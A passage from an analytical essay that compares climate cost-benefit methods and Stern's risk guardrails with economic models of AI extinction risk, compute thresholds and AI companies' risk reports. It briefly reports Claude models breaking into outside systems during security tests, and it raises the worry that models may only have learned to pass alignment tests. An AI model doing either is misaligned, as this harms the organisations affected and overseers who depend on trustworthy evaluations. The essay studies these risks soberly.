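| Trump, second term | None in most analyses | Agencies leave it out unless the law requires it |

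In early 2017 the National Academies of Sciences advised the government on how to improve the social cost of carbon (SCC). Within weeks President Trump disbanded the group of officials who calculated it and withdrew their reports, as *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts. President Biden revived the group and temporarily restored the Obama figures, adjusted for inflation.

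The Biden administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rebuilt the SCC with newer damage research and a lower discount rate rather than adopting the Stern–Stiglitz proposal. In December 2023 it published a value of $230 for 2030, more than twice the $100 that Stern and Stiglitz had asked for and nearly twice the top of Kaufman's range. In 2021 they had complained that the SCC was too low to support the Paris goals, but two years later an official who used the SCC would have approved more emissions cuts than one who used their target-based price. Stern and colleagues had predicted that correcting a few faults in the models would raise the SCC to the level the targets required.

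Trump disbanded the group again on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly required one, and in those cases to do only the minimum the law required. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles. The United States has therefore largely stopped using the SCC and has not replaced it with a target-based price.

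Aldy and colleagues hoped that regular scientific review would make it harder for a future administration to undercut the social cost of carbon. The EPA put its 2023 estimate through outside peer review, but the next administration set it aside by executive order and memorandum.

### Which price proved more stable?

Labour, coalition and Conservative governments in Britain all kept target-based carbon values after 2009, but the value for 2030 roughly tripled when the target changed. France's official carbon value for 2030, also based on a climate target, rose from €100 to €250 a tonne between the reports of two government commissions in 2008 and 2019. In both countries the price rose because governments had promised deeper emissions cuts. The US price fell by almost nine-tenths, recovered, nearly quadrupled and then mostly disappeared.

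The comparison is weak evidence about the two methods, because politics differed so much between the countries. The main British parties agreed on climate targets for most of this period, while the American parties did not. An American target-based price would have had to last through two withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, and Aldy and colleagues are probably right that it would have dropped to zero.

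Political agreement on Britain's climate targets has since weakened. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. Without the Act's targets, officials would have to base the carbon price on another goal or go back to estimating damages.

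## Cost-benefit models of AI, tested by Stern's criticisms

Economists have begun to weigh the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against the chance that it causes a catastrophe. AI could make people much richer, but many researchers think it could also escape human control and kill everyone. Some economic work on AI focuses almost entirely on this danger, while other work leaves it out, as Stern says climate modellers left out catastrophic climate risks.

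### A forecast and an impact assessment without catastrophe

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is one of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He estimated that AI can help with about 20 percent of the work people do, that using it will be profitable for about 23 percent of that work within ten years, and that it will cut costs there by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in productivity of about 0.66 percent over the decade. Acemoglu also discusses harmful new uses, such as manipulating people online, but his forecast includes only savings on existing tasks.

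Other forecasters expect far more. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) cites a forecast in which AI and other automation add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. Neither this forecast nor the lower one includes a chance of disaster.

In the impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal, the European Commission estimated that meeting the rules would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. It described the benefits, such as safer products and less discrimination, mainly in words, and did not estimate catastrophic losses. The assessment also did not include the cost of rules that legislators later added for the most powerful general-purpose models.

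A productivity forecast can reasonably leave out extinction, because it isn't meant to value AI as a whole. It becomes misleading if a government compares the forecast gain with the cost of regulation and treats the result as the full balance of costs and benefits. The government would then be ignoring a risk because the model leaves it out, which is the mistake Stern warned about.

### Jones on growth and extinction

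Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, puts extinction at the centre of his models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, asks how long people should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill them all. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−mT), where m is the extinction risk per year. In the simplest version all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximise

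EU = e^(−mT) × (N/δ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today, N is the population and δ is the pure time discount rate. (Jones writes ρ for δ, γ for η, and δ for m.) N and δ don't affect the best choice of T, because they scale the gains and losses equally. It is best to keep using the AI until

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/m

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today, because official values imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000, and consumption per person is around $40,000.

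He gives death a value of zero and uses this formula for the value of being alive:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η), or ū + ln c if η = 1

The constant ū makes life worth living. If η is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on well-being, u, however high consumption rises.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Then g/m is 10, and people should use the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10:

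| η | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/m is only 5, and people should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of η.

In a richer version, the extinction risk comes only once, when people switch the AI on. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

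p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is total discounted well-being. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The highest acceptable risks are:

| η | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

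Longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does. A person with a high η soon gains little from more money, but a second century of life is worth about as much to them as the first. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units".

### A worked example

The following calculation is a simplified illustration and not one of Jones's. Let consumption today be 1, and let a year of life now be worth 6 units of utility. AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by 50, permanently and at once, or kills everyone, which counts as zero. Taking a risk p is worthwhile if

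(1 − p) × u(50) ≥ 6

so the highest acceptable risk is p* = 1 − 6/u(50). The constant in each utility function below makes u(1) equal 6.

| η | u(c) | u(50) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 9.91 | 39% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.98 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 0.5/c² | 6.4998 | 8% |

When η is 2, well-being can never exceed 7, and multiplying consumption by 50 already brings it to 6.98. Multiplying consumption by a million instead would therefore leave the acceptable risk at 14 percent. When η is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and increasing the multiple from 50 to a million would raise the acceptable risk from 39 to 70 percent.

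### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that people will build advanced AI, and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = e × q × V

Here q is the risk of extinction, e is the percentage by which q falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so V is about 180. With a 1 percent risk and an e of 0.01, which Jones considers low, s is about 1.8 percent.

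For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that materialises after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This small reduction justifies the spending because it is multiplied by the value of everyone's life. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

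He then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly those where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

Jones gives no weight to future generations in these calculations. The danger he studies would arrive within a decade or two and kill people alive now, so discounting matters far less than it did in the Review. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future.

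### Adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Todd Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that may turn out to be harmful. The new technology is better suited to growth than the old one, and each sector chooses between them. A disaster is coming with probability μ. If so, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, and a sector already using the new technology has a probability k of being unable to give it up. The longer people go without a disaster, the less they expect one:

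μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, so after 40 quiet years μ is down to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt the technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλk × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (d − α)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, d is the damage and r is the discount rate.

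Acemoglu and Lensman set g_O at 2 percent, r at 4 percent and k at one half, and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

A better technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows with it. Raising g_N from 2.6 to 3.8 percent shrinks r − g_N from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, so the present value of a permanent loss rises sevenfold, while waiting a few more years costs relatively little. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces.

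It also depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger just as quickly when few sectors use the technology. If they discover most dangers through use, waiting will teach them less. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for later research. They argue more convincingly that firms left to themselves will adopt too fast, because firms bear only part of the damage.

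### The models of 2026

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, compare a world where AI takes over the economy with one where it doesn't. They measure welfare as

W = ∫ e^(−δt) × [C(t)^(1−η) − 1]/(1 − η) dt

where C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without the takeover and by 5 to 40 percent with it. With 30 percent growth and δ at 3 percent, people should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent if η is 1, but only 0.28 percent if η is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent if η is 2.

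These last two figures are much lower than Jones's, largely because of how Growiec and Prettner set the scale of consumption. Their results at all three values of η imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. Someone who spends $47,000 a year would then need only a dollar a year to survive. This scale makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption when η is 1.5, compared with 6 times in Jones's models. Adding a constant to their utility function to bring that value down to 6 times raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their claim that people should refuse AI unless it is almost perfectly safe therefore depends mostly on an implausibly high value of life.

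Their argument for more safety research is less fragile because they set η to 1, where the scale matters much less. At that value, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That is the most they should pay to remove the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do at any price.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, looks instead at how a company divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. The danger adds up over time, and if H is the total, the probability of catastrophe is

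P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, P is 75 percent over 18 months, so H is about 1.39. Gan considers a company that first devotes all its computing power to safety, then develops its models at the original pace while using its spare computing power for more safety research. Because the company's computing power quadruples every year, starting a year late lets it match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Under fairly pessimistic assumptions about safety research, this policy cuts the risk to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years.

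Bostrom (2026), a philosopher, reaches a very different conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by considering only people who are already alive. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might find ways to prevent their otherwise certain deaths. Bostrom compares building one to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His argument takes Jones's result about longer lives much further. It relies on medical advances that nobody has seen and gives no weight to the generations who would never be born.

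### Does the charge of excluding catastrophe hold?

Some of these economists draw on environmental economics. Acemoglu and Lensman place their model in a literature on disasters that includes Weitzman's work on climate change, and Jones says his spending model could also apply to climate change or asteroids. Gan builds on models of environmental catastrophe and on Weitzman's comparison of fixing prices with fixing quantities. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, take more from environmental thinking than the others. They propose limits on resource use and want to replace optimisation with "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough. None of these authors makes the comparison with Stern's complaints that follows.

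Stern's main complaint is that economists leave out catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the productivity forecasts and the Commission's assessment, but not of the models by Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman, Growiec and Prettner, and Gan, whose results all depend on the possibility of catastrophe. Only some of his more specific complaints are justified.

### Assumed growth

All of these economists choose AI's effect on growth in advance. Assumed growth hides damage in a climate model, but in an AI model it makes the technology look more attractive. The growth assumption matters a great deal when η is close to 1, but very little when it is 2 or more. With η at 2, replacing 10 percent growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk in Jones's model only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

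The growth that Jones assumes without AI has a larger effect. For an AI that brings infinite consumption at once, but no longer lives, his formula is

p* = 1/[1 + (η − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (η − 1)g₀/r]

where v is the value of a year of life today, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate including ordinary mortality. With η at 2, v at 6, and both g₀ and r at 2 percent, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. If growth stopped without AI, the acceptable risk would double to 14 percent, the figure in the worked example.

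Jones treats 2 percent growth without AI as permanent and safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models that treat stagnation as safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the total risk by bringing safer technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. Stern's criticism of assumed growth therefore applies to Jones, but correcting the assumption would strengthen the case for taking risks with AI, whereas in climate models it strengthens the case for caution.

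### Lasting harm short of extinction

In Jones's models, AI either enriches everyone or kills everyone. He leaves out futures in which people survive but are permanently poorer or no longer in control. Growiec and Prettner describe such futures in words, but they also treat failure as extinction in their main calculations.

Leaving out disasters short of extinction can change the answer considerably. Suppose that in the worked example, with η at 2, AI also has a 20 percent chance of permanently halving consumption. That loss would leave people with 5 units of well-being instead of 6. Including it lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 14 percent to about 8 percent.

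Acemoglu and Lensman avoid this problem because they study lasting damage without extinction. However, they measure that damage in units of output and assume that people are indifferent to risk. They accept that their approach may not suit extinction risk.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also allows for human consumption to collapse while AI systems prosper. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on a single parameter, the weight given to AI systems' consumption. At 0, their consumption is waste. At 1, they are treated as humanity's successors, and their consumption counts as much as people's. Economists have argued for decades about how much weight to give future people, and they are even less likely to agree about AI systems.

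### Where the probabilities come from

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", the same words Pindyck used about climate damage functions. For his spending model, he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, but he uses a more cautious 1 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman take a survey median of about 10 percent and double it to cover lesser disasters. Gan's 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

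Climate scientists also disagree about probabilities, but they can test their estimates against past climates and two centuries of warming. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI more capable than people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that economists such as Jones take for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm humans. Stern's complaint about deep uncertainty therefore applies more strongly to AI than to climate change.

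Jones partly avoids the difficulty by calculating the highest risk worth accepting, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. But a government would still need that estimate to decide whether the risk from AI is below the limit. With η at 2 and no gain in life expectancy, his limit is about 5 percent, and the survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are at or above it.

The spending model requires a probability as an input. If the risk is 1 percent, people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing it, but if the risk is 0.1 percent, they should spend nothing. The effectiveness of spending is just as uncertain, and Gan considers it the central unknown because nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

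### Lives measured in consumption

Stern objected to putting a price on lives, and Jones does this when he values a year of life at six years of consumption. But Jones needs some exchange rate to compare extinction with growth, and basing it on what people accept in return for taking small risks is more defensible than inventing one.

But the exchange rate comes from people facing small risks at today's incomes, and the formula gives strange results at much lower incomes. With η at 2, 7 − 1/c falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of today's level, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. Under the formula, anyone consuming less than that would be better off dead. With η at 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than either amount, and very few of them would say they'd be better off dead. This doesn't affect Jones's main results, in which nobody becomes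 poorer. But to add a severe economic collapse to the model, as Stern would want, an economist would first have to replace the utility function.

Jones also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only extinction would prevent any future generations. He notes that many people don't consider the two equivalent, and that taking their view would lead to more caution.

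*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, total utility and survival together leave out much of what makes a life good. An economist can add a term for work, freedom or friendship, but has to decide how much it is worth. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately, as Stern preferred to do with deaths and GDP, and leaves the reader to weigh them.

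### What the modellers claim

Jones writes that how much risk people should accept depends on parameters "that we cannot precisely quantify", and that simple models can show which economic forces are important. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem but would still influence people. The reply was that when ethics is complicated, it helps to analyse one part at a time.

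Stern and colleagues treated the sensitivity of climate models to their assumptions as a reason to stop relying on them. Jones treats the same sensitivity in AI models as the main finding. His defence works well for *The A.I. Dilemma*, which shows that, for anyone whose η is 2 or more, whether AI will lengthen lives matters far more than whether growth will be 10 percent or infinite. That result is useful, is not obvious in advance, and doesn't depend on a made-up probability. The defence is much weaker when an economist presents a single figure as the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner give 0.28 percent, but changing one questionable assumption multiplies that figure by more than 50.

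The models are more useful for judging whether present spending on safety is too low. Jones chose the ranges himself, so his 65 percent of runs is not a probability, and the case isn't certain, because in some runs the best spending is zero. But the gap between his results and actual spending is very large. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. A hundredfold increase since then would bring that to $5 billion a year, while 1 percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion.

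## Whether risk limits of Stern's kind can work for AI

Stern proposed a limit on climate risk, which nobody could price. He does not appear to have proposed one for AI, and his writing on AI concerns its use in climate policy. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues estimated that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year, more than data centres would add. The estimate weighs benefits against harms, as cost-benefit analysis does, but in tonnes instead of money.

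Stern's guardrail approach could work for AI only if there were credible evidence of a serious chance of disaster, a quantity that people could measure and limit, and wide agreement on the limit. The cost of staying within the limit would also have to be moderate.

### How good is the evidence?

Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide traps heat, and can check their forecasts against past climates. They still disagree about the odds, but not wildly. In Stern's 2008 figures, the chance of warming exceeding 5°C at 550 ppm CO2e was 7 percent, and the estimate is now about 5 percent.

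Estimates of the risk from AI differ much more. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The gap hardly narrowed over months of debate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to derive them from.

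They are right that these numbers aren't measurements, but a guardrail only requires people to know which side of a limit they are on, and the estimates can help with that. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the limits that British regulators apply to nuclear plants. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, or about four times the upper limit. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the upper limit but about fifty times the lower one. Even at that level, a nuclear operator would have to keep reducing the risk. The comparison is rough, since the limits apply to a single plant and people may have much more to gain from AI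 than from one power station.

There is also some direct evidence of AI systems doing unintended harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. These incidents make loss of control more credible, but we cannot estimate from them how likely a far more capable system would be to cause a catastrophe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried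 about future ones. Climate economists face the same problem of extrapolation when they extend a damage function from 1°C of warming to 5°C.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

AI companies have made the most detailed attempts to show that the present risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on a chain of claims. It rates severe misalignment that pervades a model undetected as very unlikely, but rates preventing a catastrophe from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely", so most of the reassurance comes from the first judgement. If the chance of such misalignment is 2 percent and safeguards would stop the resulting harm 60 percent of the time, the remaining risk is 0.8 percent. If the figures are 5 percent and 50 percent, it is 2.5 percent. Neither pair of numbers is obviously wrong, but only the first puts the risk below a limit of 1 percent.

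METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument but did not investigate independently.

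In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier risk report's treatment of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent"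 at best, and points out that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence before anyone talks of verifying that a system is safe.

The evidence on AI risk is weaker than the evidence Stern had in 2008. It is enough to reject the view that the danger is negligible, but not enough to tell whether a particular model is within a 1 percent limit.

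### What to limit

A limit on greenhouse gases works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate no matter who emits it, and anyone with the right instrument can measure its concentration in the air. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies can estimate it in advance, and auditors can check it against the chips used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

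California's threshold already misses some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

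Better algorithms are the main reason. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a model trained with C operations after t months is as capable as one that would have needed

C × 2^(t/h)

operations at the start. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that h had been about eight months over the previous decade. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today takes only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and recent progress has probably been faster. It is as though a tonne of carbon dioxide warmed the planet nearly three times as much each year as it had the year before. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would soon cover many small developers, most of them harmless.

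Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lab would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does because it also reflects better algorithms. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Labs also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so the same number would mean different things at different labs.

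Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example the share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and just over half of the compute serves customers. They argue that thorough auditing could keep the error in a company's declared figures to about 6 percent even if it tried to cheat. A limit on the share is easier to define than a limit on capability, but it lets total compute keep growing. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, 20 percent of the total will be more compute than the original 66 percent after about ten months. The rule would delay dangerous models but wouldn't keep the danger below any particular level.

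### Thresholds in company policies and EU rules

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold, which correspond loosely to stages in the climate problem:

| Climate policy | AI policy | How well people can measure the AI quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Training compute | Well |
| Warming | Capabilities | Partly, by testing models |
| Chance of catastrophe | Risk | Only by rough estimation |

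Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk but is the least reliable indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only to identify models that need closer examination. Capability thresholds would trigger extra safety measures. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm, so it is the same kind of rule as Stern's guardrail. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

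In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it is running is acceptable. In practice, they say, estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, and a strict threshold would reward whoever produced the lowest estimate. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capabilities. Risk thresholds would only inform decisions, which gives them a much weaker role than they have under Stern's rule.

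They also say that whoever sets the threshold has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safety measures should count. Setting the threshold therefore involves the trade-off that a guardrail is meant to avoid, as it did when Stern chose 550 ppm.

Companies have mostly tied their risk limits to AI capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 matched safety measures to specific capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. This wording resembles Stern's approach, but each company decides what counts as intolerable.

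The EU has made the approach more formal. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, for dangers including loss of control and help with biological weapons. They must explain which tiers they consider acceptable, leave a margin of safety, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The code doesn't set a common value for the acceptable chance of catastrophe, so each developer still chooses its equivalent of Stern's ε, and regulators review the choice.

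### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research, which could make models more capable faster than people can learn to control them. Anthropic's August risk report announced a revised version of this threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but that they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

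Stern would approve of acting on a forecast, since a limit that applies only after the danger has appeared comes too late. But Anthropic's threshold now works more as a warning than as a limit, because crossing it did not oblige the company to stop. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that stops alone may be overtaken by less careful rivals. A government that cuts emissions alone has a similar complaint, though its cuts still lower the total.

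Outsiders also have trouble checking such a threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The concentration of carbon dioxide can be published without helping competitors emit more.

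Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. These incidents seem to have changed the companies' behaviour more than any threshold set in advance.

### What waiting would cost

Stern could argue that staying within his limit would cost 1 or 2 percent of GDP. The cost of a limit on AI depends on what people would lose by getting more capable systems later, and forecasts of that loss differ by a factor of about 100. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay leaves output about 7 percent lower for as long as the fast growth lasts. Under Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66 percent gain over ten years, the same delay lowers output by less than 0.1 percent.

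The greatest harm a delay could do is to let people die whom AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If a superintelligence would have saved all of them, as Bostrom hopes it might, then for people already alive a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. That threshold is lower if AI would lengthen lives less. In Gan's model, spending a year on safety first cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent, far more than Bostrom's threshold requires. If researchers learned nothing that year about making AI safer, the delay would not meet the threshold. The dispute over delay is therefore largely about what researchers would do with the time.

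AI also has no equivalent of the low-carbon substitutes that made Stern's limit affordable. A solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal-fired power station without the emissions, but nobody has shown how to build an AI system that could cure most diseases but could not do great harm. Specialised models can provide some of the benefits, and Dean and Larsen's rule would leave plenty of compute for running existing models for customers. But the optimists' forecasts depend on the same general capabilities that worry everyone else, so a limit would probably sacrifice the most benefit where the danger is greatest.

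### Requiring a cost-benefit test first

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer put the burden of proof on those who want limits. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default unless there is a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and should weigh benefits and costs before imposing precautionary rules. This has an advantage over the guardrail approach because it requires regulators to count a technology's benefits, including the medical benefits of AI, as well as its dangers.

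As with climate models, a test that counts only harms with known probabilities gives catastrophe a value of zero. Officials can avoid this by starting from a rule's cost and working out how large a benefit would justify it, as American guidance on regulation has long allowed when they can't quantify a benefit. Suppose a safety rule costs $30 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of American GDP. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The rule is justified if it lowers the yearly chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 110,000. If AI did not also lengthen lives, even a loss of 7 percent of GDP would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by 0.06 percentage points.

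An explicit test need not favour inaction, so people who share Stern's worries have little reason to fear it. The rules most likely to fail would be those that sound protective but do little. A compute threshold that misses some of the leading models might well fail, because its supporters would have to explain how it reduces the risk at all.

### Institutions and resilience

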